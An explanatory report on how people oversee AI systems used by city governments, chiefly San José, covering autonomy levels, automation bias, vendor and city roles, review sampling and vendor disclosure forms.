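# Human oversight of city AI systems: vendor and city roles, retrospective review and staff training

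## What human oversight of a city's AI system consists of

City governments already use artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2025, the City of San José's *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* listed AI systems in use in the California city, including a tool that speeds up building permit reviews and a citywide network of license plate readers. Such systems make mistakes, and human oversight is the work people do to catch and deal with those mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk that requires it. Intervening means approving, correcting, overriding or stopping the system.

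A company usually builds a city's AI system and a public department uses it. This makes oversight harder, because the people who notice an error often work for a different employer than the people who can fix its cause.

### How a city comes to run an AI system

The process usually starts when a department wants to do something faster or cheaper. The owning department is the one that uses the system and is responsible for it, and the vendor is the company that builds, supplies or runs it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Some cities do help build their systems, though. San José's IT department led a road-safety pilot that used cameras on city vehicles to gather footage for training a model, according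 to the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*.

A city may review an AI system before a department starts using it. Under the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), the department takes its proposal to the city's digital privacy officer, who works in the IT department and estimates the risk mainly from whether the people affected can opt out and how severe the harm could be. If the risk warrants a full review, the department proposing the system completes an impact assessment form, which covers matters such as fairness, human oversight and liability. The vendor completes a FactSheet, a standard set of technical questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office then approve or reject the proposal, and some cases go to the city council. Staff get training before launch, often from the vendor.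 Once the system is in use, front-line staff work with its outputs every day, and the results affect residents. The department reports on the system once a year.

Many purchases go through a shorter process. Johnson and colleagues found that employees bought cheap tools with a city purchasing card, used free ones, or joined contracts that other governments had already negotiated. Vendors also added AI features to software that a city was already paying for. In some cities, the staff responsible for AI did not know what their colleagues were using, so they could not plan oversight for it. San Francisco requires its departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about systems already in use, with exceptions for internal administration and cybersecurity, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*.

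### The four levels of autonomy

A system's level of autonomy is how much it does before a person must or can act. On San José's impact assessment form, the department picks one of four descriptions of this level. To see how they differ, suppose a city receives a few hundred pothole reports a week. A system reads each report and its photo, marks the report as urgent, routine or a duplicate, and sends work orders to the repair crews.

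1. "System operates automatically with no human intervention." The orders go out, and nobody checks the ranking then or later.
2. "System operates automatically with occasional retrospective reviews by humans." The orders go out in the same way, but once a month a road supervisor pulls a batch of old reports and compares the rankings with the photos. Retrospective review means checking a system's past outputs after they have taken effect.
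3. "System operates automatically with opportunity for human to override any individual action." A dispatcher can see the rankings as they come in and can move a report from routine to urgent. An override is a person's reversal of a single action that the system took or proposed.
4. "System produces recommendations but cannot act without human intervention." The system proposes a ranking, and no crew moves until the dispatcher has accepted or changed it. This arrangement is approval before action.

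Override and approval before action can look identical on the dispatcher's screen, but they work differently when the dispatcher is away. With an override, the system's ranking takes effect unless somebody objects, whereas with approval before action, the reports wait until somebody returns. An override therefore suits work where delay is harmful and a wrong ranking is easy to reverse, and approval suits actions that are hard to undo. Although the form presents the four arrangements as alternatives, a department can combine them, for instance by having a dispatcher approve every order and a supervisor review a sample each month.

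The City of San José's review treats a system with no oversight as riskier than one where a person must act on each output. The city's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) also prohibits fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety "with no meaningful human oversight". The word "meaningful" matters because a department can tick the box for approval before action and still have very little oversight.

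### What the level leaves open

The level sets when a person can act, but not who that person is, what they can see, or whether they have the time, knowledge and authority to act well. San José's form covers part of this in separate questions, where the department states whether the vendor, the city or both will intervene, lists the roles that will handle the system, describes their training and names who may stop or limit its use.

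Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- **Causal power:** some action open to them really changes the system or its effects. A dispatcher whose corrections never reach the crews lacks it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognize a risk and to choose the action that would reduce it. A dispatcher who sees the ranking without the photo has little to go on.
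- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so uneventful that the mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and no competing goal pulls them away from it.

These conditions come from philosophical and psychological argument, and the paper does not measure how much each one contributes, but they fit real failures well. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, each with a different amount of support. Advisers had the authority to override the sorting, so San José's form would have counted the system as one with an opportunity to override. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers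 had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Overseers can have the knowledge and power to intervene but still lack the intention to do so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. EDPS reports that many passed them without proper review, working under targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Smaller incentives can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding the system when they doubt they could justify it in writing.

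Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite other evidence against it. The bias grows as the system gets better. If the pothole rankings are right for months, the dispatcher reasonably shifts attention elsewhere and is less likely to notice when they go wrong. Experiments on reviewers have found the bias in experienced professionals too.

Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that approval before action is always the safest level of oversight. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating. This doesn't prove automation bias, since the ratings may often have been right. But if officers agreed because a computer had produced the rating, the decision was in effect automated.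 EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organization presume that the system is acting on its own and design the oversight accordingly.

### Correcting an output, changing the model, stopping the system

Suppose the pothole system ranks reports written in Vietnamese too low because its training data contained few of them. People can intervene in three ways, and the vendor and the city have very different powers over each.

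The first is to correct one output. For example, a dispatcher who reads Vietnamese sees that a report of a deep hole is marked as routine and changes it to urgent. City staff can usually do this alone if the vendor has built a way to do it. A vendor can do it alone where its own employees check outputs before the city receives them. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that public buyers too often leave such controls to the vendor's design choices, and may end up with an override that staff can't use because the interface is poor or the time too short. They propose that buyers specify in the purchase how staff override or suspend the system, to whom they pass uncertain cases, and which roles hold which rights. The proposal draws on existing literature, and the paper leaves testing it in practice to later work.

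Correcting one output gets one street repaired, but the next Vietnamese report will probably get the same low ranking, because the model, the part of the system that turns reports into rankings, has not changed. Changing the model means retraining it, replacing it or adjusting its settings, which is usually up to the vendor. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often refused cities access to their models and training data, citing intellectual property. Vendors can also change a model against the city's wishes, and some of the interviewed employees could not opt out of new AI features. The questions that the City of San José suggests for vendors therefore include whether users may stay on the current model after an update, and whether staff corrections help to calibrate the system later. Who updates the model varies even within one city. The City of San José's *AI Reviews & Inventory*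 shows that city staff can update the translation model themselves, while the bus-signal vendor retrains its own.

A city without access to the model can still intervene. Gaube and colleagues count changes to the task, the staffing and the organization of the work as interventions, alongside retraining. For example, the road department could send every report in Vietnamese straight to a person without the vendor's help.

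Stopping the system is the bluntest intervention, and in principle the decision belongs to the city. San José's policy requires the city to stop a system that no longer provides a positive outcome, unless the chief information officer grants an exception, and lets the city phase the system out if stopping it suddenly would badly disrupt services. A vendor that runs the system on its own computers can also stop it, whether or not the city is ready. In practice, a city's ability to stop a system depends on how deeply it is built into other software. One city in the interviews by Johnson and colleagues stopped paying for Zoom because of discomfort with its AI notetaker. Employees elsewhere struggled to switch off AI features in office software that their city needed.

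To stop a system, a city also needs a fallback, which is a way to continue the service when the system is switched off or wrong. In the pothole city, dispatchers could read the reports themselves in order of arrival. San José's form includes a question on whether and how the city could provide the service without the system. The city's *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024) makes managers responsible for having an alternative or backup for critical systems while staff resolve an incident. A fallback can decay if the dispatchers who knew the roads retire and their successors have only ever accepted the system's rankings, because the city then has a manual procedure but few staff who can carry it out well. One safeguard in EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is to test periodically how well staff decide without the system.

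### When oversight is effective

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right aim, but a city can seldom observe it directly because it would have to know what would have happened without the oversight. A more practical test is whether people find the errors that matter, correct them and prevent them from recurring. An error matters when it could hurt someone, deprive them of money or a service, or repeatedly affect the same group. An error that gets a routine pothole repaired two days early does not matter. The same test applies to a translation tool, a gunshot detector or a welfare model, though the errors that matter differ greatly.

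Errors can be hard for a dispatcher to find, because the dispatcher sees one report at a time and the bias against Vietnamese reports appears only across hundreds. Retrospective review can reveal the bias if the sample is well chosen. EDPS suggests reviewing a fixed share of the logs, for example 10%, and including different kinds of outcome. A supervisor who reviews only the reports marked urgent will find crews sent out unnecessarily but miss the dangerous hole that the system closed as a duplicate. Counting overrides is a poor substitute for this review, because a low count could mean that the system is accurate or that the dispatcher is inattentive. Planting known errors, which is also on the checklist, helps to distinguish between the two.

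Cities disagree about who should monitor and evaluate their AI systems. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often provided no performance evaluations after a system went into use. Some city employees ran their own evaluations and had to invent the measures, while seven of the 19 thought vendors should do the monitoring and audits. Although vendors know their systems best, they have little reason to publicize poor results. Cities have more reason to look for such results but often lack the data or expertise.

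Preventing repeat errors depends on what happens after a correction. San José's incident plan covers failures of oversight as well as failures of the system. For example, it lists a system that sporadically blocks a human override as a medium-risk incident. Staff are to pause the affected system, find the root cause, add safeguards against a repeat, and test the system before it returns to service. If the root cause is in the model, the city needs the vendor's cooperation for much of this work. EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not be used until it is fixed. By that standard, if a dispatcher has to move the same kind of Vietnamese report up the list every morning, the city has a problem to take to its vendor, even though the dispatcher is doing the job well.

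## San José: translation, bus signals and live meetings

San José publishes some of the assessments its departments complete, so outsiders can see how staff answered the oversight questions for real systems. The city's digital privacy office has kept a public list of AI systems, the *AI Reviews & Inventory*, since January 2023, and three entries include a completed impact assessment form. Google AutoML Translation translates messages between residents and 311, the city's non-emergency helpline. LYT.transit, made by LYT, adjusts traffic signals so buses wait less. Wordly translates city council meetings live.

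The forms are a few years old. The web address of the AutoML form includes a timestamp of 10 January 2023. The LYT form mentions work planned for "late January-early February", and its entry lists a software update expected in 2023, which suggests the form dates from the same winter. The City Clerk's Office completed the Wordly form while it was still testing the tool, which the council first used in April 2024.

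| | AutoML (311 messages) | LYT (bus signals) | Wordly (live meetings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning department | Information Technology | Transportation | City Clerk's Office |
| Date of form | January 2023 | Around January 2023 | Before mid-April 2024 |
| Level of autonomy | Automatic, with occasional retrospective review | Automatic, with occasional retrospective review | Automatic, with occasional retrospective review |
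| Who intervenes | Vendor and city | Vendor and city | City only |
| Roles | Technical lead, product and project manager, technical manager | LYT: overall management. City: signal communications, timing and performance | City Clerk's Office, City Manager's Office |
| Training | Zoom session with a subject-matter expert; documents on SharePoint | A couple of sessions with LYT, included in the contract | Sessions with the vendor from the start of roll-out |
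| Fallback | Correct the wrongly translated text | Switch priority off | Manual translation |
| Latest known status | In the city's inventory in 2024 | On all bus routes since October 2025 | In use in February 2025 |

All three departments chose the second of the form's four levels, so the output takes effect before anyone checks it. Although they gave the same answer, a wrong bus prediction shows up within minutes, when the bus arrives early or late, while a wrong translation can go unnoticed until somebody compares it with the original.

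### Translation for the 311 helpline

San José launched its 311 platform in English in 2017 and added Spanish and Vietnamese in October 2020. It first tried a translation feature that came with the software. According to the city's 2023 account, *San José Non-English Access and Engagement*, two of three Spanish speakers and five of seven Vietnamese speakers preferred simplified English to the feature's translations, some of which were offensive.

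The city used AutoML to train Google's general translation model further on its own examples. Each example paired an English sentence with its Spanish or Vietnamese translation, using the vocabulary of common 311 requests such as potholes and illegal dumping. Staff had thought they needed at least 10,000 pairs but managed with 1,178 for Spanish and 2,049 for Vietnamese. The model still couldn't translate misspelled words and had trouble with some terms that matter to a city, including "fire hydrant" and "graffiti".

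Twenty people tested the model by rating 100 sentences as good, acceptable or needing work. A sentence passed if three out of four evaluators agreed on its rating. Where sentences failed, the city used a human translator to retrain the model. The evaluators rated the city's version 22% to 51% better than Google's free translation. This is good evidence that the extra training helped, though 100 sentences are too few to reveal rare errors reliably.

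The city also published BLEU scores, a standard automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations. It calculates what share of the machine's words also occur in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score, from 0 to 100, is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a deduction for translations that are too short. Because BLEU matches words rather than meaning, it penalizes good paraphrases. Suppose the human translator wrote "There is a big hole in my road" and the machine wrote "There is a large pothole on my street." The sentences share half their words but no run of four, so the machine's sentence would score zero on its own. Testers therefore calculate BLEU over many sentences at once.

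AutoML scored 34.13 translating Vietnamese to English and 74.37 translating English to Vietnamese. It scored 67.38 from Spanish to English and 57.7 from English to Spanish. The inventory's rough guide describes scores of 30 to 39 as "understandable to good translations" and scores above 60 as often better than human translation.

The model's BLEU score is about twice as high for English to Vietnamese as for Vietnamese to English, but Google strongly discourages comparing these scores across languages or across different collections of text. The city repeats this warning in the same entry. One reason for caution is that written Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so a program that splits text at spaces counts syllables in Vietnamese and words in English. The privacy office nevertheless concluded that Vietnamese to English was the weak direction and asked the city to improve it. The difference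 in scores doesn't prove that this direction was weaker, but the low score was a reason to look more closely, and staff had also found Vietnamese harder to translate.

Errors from Vietnamese to English are also the hardest to notice. A resident writes in Vietnamese and the call center agent reads the request in English. If the English is fluent but wrong, the agent has little reason to doubt it, and the resident, who could spot the error, sees only Vietnamese text. The city has an online form for reporting incorrect website translations, but residents can only report what they see, which is mostly text translated from English. They may not know that a machine translated their message, since staff wrote that residents "would not be able to notice any difference as the translation is seamless". Retrospective review by someone who reads both languages is therefore the most reliable way to find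 these errors.

It is unclear who does that review. The three roles on the form are all in the IT department and do not include the call center agents who rely on the translations every day. Staff training consists of a Zoom session with an expert on the system and documents on SharePoint, the city's file-sharing site. The department gave no details of what the session covers, so staff may learn to judge translations or only to operate the software.

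San José's PDF copy of the form has a line under the question about autonomy that the web version omits: "the csv file needs to be set up every 18 months." The department didn't explain which CSV file (a plain-text table) it meant or who sets it up. Elsewhere on the form, it mentions CSV files of translation pairs that auditors could examine. The city's 2023 account also mentions 18 months, as the interval at which Google's base model learns from AutoML, and concludes that the city needs to add more training pairs. Neither source connects that interval with the line about the CSV file.

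The answer on fallback is weak, because correcting a wrongly translated text doesn't help if the whole system goes down. The city probably had a better answer available, since its call center took 1,803 calls from Vietnamese speakers in 2022 and 5,065 calls in Spanish that went to live agents.

It is uncertain whether 311 still uses AutoML in 2026. The City of San José's *City Innovation* page from that year mentions tests of AI for language translation but does not name a product.

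### Priority for buses at traffic signals

LYT's model uses a bus's position, speed, route and punctuality to predict when the bus will reach the next intersections. The system then sends the signals a request to give the bus priority, for example by extending a green light. The transportation department considered having staff watch the buses and make each request by hand, but rejected this as unfeasible. Automatic operation suits the task well because a request is useful for only a short time and a bad one usually only makes someone wait longer.

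Before the system went into use, city staff rode the buses and compared LYT's predicted arrival times with when the buses actually reached the intersections. The test was inexpensive, needed no access to the model and checked the prediction that the rest of the system depends on. LYT itself tracks the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual arrival times. If one prediction is 4 seconds too early and another is 10 seconds too late, the mean absolute error is 7 seconds. The company retrains the model every week on new trips. Each trip shows when the bus actually arrived, so LYT can check its predictions automatically, whereas checking a translation requires a bilingual reader.

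The LYT form also divides the work more clearly than the other two. LYT manages the system overall, one city team monitors communications with the signals, and another manages signal timing and performance. The contract includes a couple of sessions in which LYT teaches city staff how the system works and which settings to monitor day to day. Vendor training makes sense for a technical product, but staff who learn only from the vendor will mostly look for the problems the vendor expects.

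Faults may still go unnoticed for a while. The department wrote that operators and residents would not know directly when something was wrong, but could infer it from a flashing signal or from buses waiting a long time at an intersection. Staff can also log in to LYT's web portal to follow buses and priority requests live.

LYT has the best fallback of the three. If staff switch priority off, buses wait at red lights as they did before the project. This fallback is also unlikely to get worse over time, because it doesn't depend on a skill that staff need to practice.

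The published form describes a much smaller installation than the one now in use, covering bus routes 66 and 68 and 122 intersections. According to the City of San José's *Centralized Transit Signal Priority* page, all rapid, frequent and local routes of the Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority (VTA), the regional bus operator, have used the technology since 31 October 2025, and the upgrade covers 671 signals.

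The city's claims about the benefits have grown too. *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI* (2026), from the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan, reports a 20% increase in bus speeds and a 50% cut in red-light waits during the 2023 pilot. A 20% increase in speed would shorten a 60-minute trip to 50 minutes. The announcement gives no baseline period or method, so readers can't check the 20% figure.

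VTA's own measurements on Route 57, which runs through San José and neighboring Santa Clara, were less impressive. According to the agency's *Trips Reliability Improvement and Performance System (TRIPS) Final Implementation Report* (2025), total run times stayed roughly stable, and northbound trips became slightly slower. VTA had aimed for a 5% to 10% change in travel time, but still judged that the trial had generally met its goals, partly because southbound buses spent less time at stops.

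These results don't refute the mayor's figure, because LYT controlled priority at only 15 of the 38 equipped intersections on Route 57, and a different vendor's system served the rest. The data also covered a short period, and VTA didn't separate the effects of traffic, construction or weather. Still, the results are a good reason for the city to publish its method.

A review of bus times alone would also miss harm to other road users. The transportation department warned that an inaccurate system could lengthen delays on side streets, and people at VTA's public meetings raised concerns about pedestrian and cyclist safety. To find such problems, the city would have to measure waiting times for everyone at the intersection.

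### Live translation of council meetings

Wordly converts speech into text, translates the text and can read the translation aloud. San José first used it at a council meeting on 16 April 2024, according to Government Technology's *San Jose AI Initiative Boosts Accessibility, but by How Much?*. Cost was a major reason for adopting it. San José Spotlight reported that Wordly's first year cost $82,000, including setup and staff training, while the city had budgeted $400,000 a year for eight Spanish and Vietnamese interpreters.

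On its form, the Clerk's Office named only the city as intervening in the system. City staff can correct some errors by setting how Wordly translates a phrase or pronounces a name. But the office also stated that only vendors or other third parties design, deploy or maintain the system. Wordly wrote in its FactSheet that it tests its models at least quarterly and replaces them when newer ones do better. Customers "have no need to opt into improvements", and the updates are "generally transparent" to them, which in software usually means users don't notice the change.

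The form's answer is defensible if intervening means correcting a particular translation. But changing the model is also a way to intervene, and it affects every later meeting. Most updates probably improve the translation, but staff may check how the system handles a phrase in March and get a different result in June, without having approved a change or knowing that they should check again.

Retrospective review also comes too late for some errors in a live meeting. On 4 February 2025, the council discussed 988, the national hotline for people in a mental health crisis. Lucila Ortiz, political director of the community group Working Partnerships USA, told San José Spotlight that the on-screen text kept showing 908. Wordly also translated the name of LUNA, an activist group, as "moon". Staff could prevent both errors from recurring by adding the terms to Wordly's glossary, but that would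 not help a viewer who had already written down the wrong number. An opportunity to override the translation would suit live meetings better. For instance, a bilingual employee could follow the translation and announce corrections immediately.

Wordly's accuracy figures give little weight to such errors. The company measures transcription by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken. It puts the rate below 5% for the five most commonly used languages. For someone speaking 150 words a minute, a rate just under 5% means nearly 450 errors an hour. Most will be harmless, but the measure counts 908 in place of 988 as one error, the same as a wrong article. San Francisco Public Press' *As Bay Area Cities Adopt Real-Time AI Translation for Public Meetings* describes a 15-minute trial in Cantonese, in which reporters found that Wordly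 accurately reflected another city's budget discussion overall, though this doesn't rule out occasional serious mistakes.

San José has paid more attention to participation than to accuracy. City Clerk Toni Taber told Government Technology that the city would assess the tool quarterly by gathering feedback from community groups and checking whether more people used it to speak at meetings. In 2025, Mahan said that participation by Spanish speakers had risen by 300%, based on a Spanish broadcast with 64 YouTube views and a later one with 307. San José Spotlight found that a broadcast the following month had 63. View counts vary with the topic of the meeting and do not measure translation accuracy.

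The fallback is manual translation by human interpreters. Taber explained in 2025 that the city hires them when the clerk, a council committee or other staff expect they will be needed. This works for a controversial item known in advance. It is less useful if Wordly fails halfway through an ordinary meeting, because there may be no interpreter in the building.

### How many outputs a review should cover

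None of the three departments stated how many outputs it reviews or how often. "Occasional" could mean a hundred messages a month or five a year, and a review of five messages will usually find no errors.

Suppose a share p of 311 translations is wrong, and a bilingual reviewer picks n of them at random. Each translation is correct with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that the sample contains at least one error is therefore:

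1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample must include at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) messages to have a 95% chance of containing a wrong translation, where p is the share of translations that are wrong. That is 59 messages if 5% are wrong and 299 if 1% are wrong.

| Messages reviewed | Chance of at least one error if 5% are wrong | Chance of at least one error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
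| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The workload is manageable. At two minutes per message, a reviewer can check 59 messages in about two hours and 299 in about ten. The table also helps interpret the city's original test of AutoML. If 1% of translations had a particular serious fault, a random set of 100 sentences would have had a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

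These numbers assume that the reviewer recognizes every error. If 5% of translations are wrong, a reviewer who notices only 80% of errors needs to check 74 messages instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of catching one. A random sample may also include too few messages in a particular language direction. If one translated message in ten goes from Vietnamese to English, a random sample of 59 will include only about six of them, with a 26% chance that any of the six contains an error at the same 5% error rate. The city would do better to draw 59 messages from each of the four language directions, or 236 in all.

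One error in 59 messages is consistent with a true error rate from below 0.1% to about 9%, so the reviewer would need a larger sample to estimate the rate. The reviewer should also consider the error's effects before deciding whether a low rate is acceptable.

The less often the city reviews a system, the longer an error can persist. A fault that appears the day after an annual review may affect residents for a year. An annual review of Wordly could also miss several model changes. A sensible schedule would include a regular sample and an extra one after each update, so the vendor would have to tell the city when it updates the system.

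### Risk ratings, annual reports and the power to stop a system

San José's process includes a risk rating before the form. According to the City of San José's AI Handbook of March 2024, the digital privacy officer judges the severity of potential harm in this rating by five factors: the type of output, the level of oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effect lasts and whether the city can reverse it. When the level of risk is unclear, the officer should normally choose the higher category.

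Translation for 311 shows why someone outside the department that owns the system should make this judgment. When the IT department was asked what could go wrong if AutoML was inaccurate, it wrote that "there could be some angry residents". The privacy office wrote that residents could lose services, which is closer to what a resident faces when a mistranslated report goes to the wrong crew. About six months after the date of the form, the City of San José's *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (2023) listed 311 translation among the systems that need a review because they can deny or enable access to city services.

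After launch, the department may have to submit an annual usage report under the system's Data Usage Protocol. The city may require this protocol, which sets rules for how it collects, uses and shares data, for medium-risk and high-risk systems. The report is typically one or two pages and covers the project, the department's plans for it and measures such as accuracy, effectiveness and cost. The handbook doesn't require the department to state how many outputs staff reviewed, how many errors they found or what happened next, so a report could include a good accuracy figure even if nobody had reviewed any outputs that year.

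The 2024 version of the form improves on the older ones by adding questions about who in the city is accountable if the system fails, who has the authority to stop or limit its use, and what the city can do if a vendor doesn't meet its obligations. The published forms for AutoML, LYT and Wordly lack these questions. The transportation department wrote that the city can turn bus priority off, for example, but didn't say who may decide to do so. The form has also spread beyond San José. Slides from 2025 by the GovAI Coalition, which San José helped found, include an impact assessment form among the coalition's updated templates.

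San José's AI policy of June 2024 separately requires city staff who discover that an AI system has caused harm to report it within 24 hours to their supervisor, the digital privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations. Staff can only report harm that somebody recognizes, so the rule depends on the same reviews that the forms leave vague.

The city has acknowledged this weakness. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. San José later graded itself on the framework's 72 items, from 1 (no action) to 4 (an established practice that constantly improves). It averaged 2.8 for understanding the context of its systems, 2.3 for governance, 2.3 for acting on risks and 1.7 for measuring them. The city attributed the low measurement score partly to items about developing models, since it buys most of its systems.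 It also found that it needed procedures for documenting system errors and for detecting drift, a change in a system's performance over time. It planned to explore working with an outside partner on better evaluations.

### The street-camera pilot

Reviewing outputs can show whether a system does its job accurately, but it is less useful for deciding whether the city should use AI for that job at all. That question became central in San José's street-camera pilot.

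In July 2023, the city council directed staff to evaluate whether object detection could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. According to the magazine Governing, a city-owned Toyota with half a dozen small cameras drove through South San José three times, starting in December. Four companies then ran the footage through their AI systems to check whether people were living in the parked vehicles. The city also considered looking for tent encampments. Officials hoped to connect homeless people with services, while advocates feared more encampment sweeps and more impounded vehicles.

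The city had anticipated some of these concerns, and its privacy office was already working on a community assessment with Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that residents wanted to know whether the city would use the technology for enforcement, public safety or help with housing. Many feared that the city would use it to penalize people who lived in vehicles. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waits for shelter, which better object detection would not solve.

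While the assessment was still underway in 2024, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story on the pilot, and the public reacted fiercely. The city then shifted its goals from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese give the newspaper much of the credit, arguing that its article raised many of the same concerns as the assessment but was more successful in getting the city to respond. Both work at Data & Society, so they had no obvious reason to play down their own institute's influence. The assessment probably still affected the outcome by giving the city a better goal. No one can tell from this case whether the city would have changed course without the article, because the article and the assessment put pressure on it at the same time.

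Their main criticism is that such an assessment rarely includes anything that forces an organization to act on it. They recommend reporting findings directly to senior decision-makers and holding sessions in public, with some separate sessions for the people most at risk. City staff told them that an earlier or more public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns in the article.

Data & Society has since worked with the GovAI Coalition to turn the method into a guide for other cities, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026). The guide sets out two 90-minute sessions with each community group. The first introduces AI, and the second collects people's hopes and concerns about the system. The guide advises cities to start while they are still defining the problem and to publish the resulting report. The method doesn't measure a system's effects, so it complements a review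 of outputs but can't replace one.

In September 2025, the City of San José announced that the cameras had identified potholes with 97% accuracy and trash or debris with 88% accuracy. It didn't define accuracy, which could mean several things. If it means the system labeled 97% of all images correctly, and only 3% of the images showed a pothole, a system that never reported a pothole would do equally well. If it means 97% of the reported potholes were real, crews would seldom make a wasted trip, but the city wouldn't know how many potholes the system missed. To judge the pilot, residents would need both the share of reports that were correct and the share of real potholes that the system found.

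The announcement also leaves some doubt about the change of purpose. It uses the present tense to describe the pilot's AI as trained to spot lived-in vehicles as well as potholes, illegal dumping and parking violations. This may describe only the original 2023 project, because the plans for the second phase concern bike lanes, sidewalks, construction signs and traffic cones. The Toyota Mobility Foundation gave $260,000 for that phase, which also puts cameras on vehicles such as street sweepers. By February 2026, the mayor's office described the object detection as deployed, while the city's innovation page still described AI for road safety as being tested.

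## The GovAI Coalition's vendor FactSheet and contract terms

San José did not define accuracy when it announced the results of its camera pilot, and cities often struggle to interpret the figures vendors give them. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance measures but didn't know how to tell whether the results were good. City employees also described vendors that refused to say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups or whether they would train their models on the city's data. Sometimes the city didn't know what to ask, as when one team arranged a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor that it might give false information.

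San José and other public agencies founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 to ask vendors such questions jointly. Interest in generative AI was growing, and agencies worried that vendors knew far more about the systems than they did, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* by Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026). A vendor risks more by ignoring a form used by hundreds of potential customers than by ignoring one city's questionnaire. A standard form also saves vendors work. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes the aim as standardizing expectations so that companies can develop one solution for hundreds of agencies.

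The coalition grew from 140 member agencies in January 2024 (Gehami, Doty and Jacquez, 2024, *Government AI Coalition* slides) to more than 850 by August 2025. Vendor participation grew more slowly. The coalition had hoped to collect 200 completed FactSheets by March 2025, but it had just over 50 that August, according to its GovAI Coalition slides from that month.

### What the FactSheet covers

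The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions for vendors, most of them about the system's purpose, data and performance. Five of its subjects directly concern oversight, and each leaves something for the city to follow up.

| Subject | What the vendor describes | What the city still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How it monitors the tool for problems, and how users can monitor performance | Which figures the city will see, and how often |
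| Overwriting | Whether a person can overwrite outputs | Who can do it, and whether the output has already taken effect |
| Feedback | Whether overwritten outputs help calibrate the system | How soon a correction changes later outputs, and who checks the correction |
| Updates | How often it updates the model, whether users can stay on the current one, and what documentation is available | How much notice staff get |
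| Flagging problems | How the agency can report bias, discrimination or poor performance | How quickly the vendor must respond |

The question on overwriting doesn't distinguish between an override and approval before action, so a vendor could answer "yes" for either.

The city can tell from the vendor's answer on feedback whether its corrections have any lasting effect. If they do, the model can also learn staff mistakes, so somebody should check a sample of corrections before the vendor trains the model on them.

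The form's guidance on flagging problems mentions ways to review the system's past actions, which is the closest the form comes to retrospective review. It has no question about how long the vendor keeps records of those actions. A city that plans an annual review should ask the vendor, because it couldn't review outputs that the vendor had deleted after, say, 90 days.

The EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, but the FactSheet is voluntary unless a buyer requires it. Its value therefore depends heavily on what vendors choose to write.

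### What vendors disclosed and left out

Kuehnert and colleagues analyzed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers using criteria from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial disclosure and 3 meant substantive disclosure.

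Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3, the top score, on intended use and its limits. They disclosed much less about how they had built and tested the systems. On training data, 22 scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even the vendors that scored 2 rarely stated which places or populations their data came from, so a city could not judge whether the data resembled its own residents.

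On evaluation, 22 again scored 1, and no answer about performance scored 3. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate. Vendors that did report results usually described the test data only as internal or proprietary, and none used a public dataset. Most vendors also scored 1 on governance, where some left fields blank or gave broken links.

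The missing test results make later monitoring harder. If a vendor reports 90% accuracy from internal testing and a city's own review finds 82%, the system may have become worse, or the vendor may have tested it on easier cases. Without a description of the test, the city can't tell which, and the vendor can dispute the city's result.

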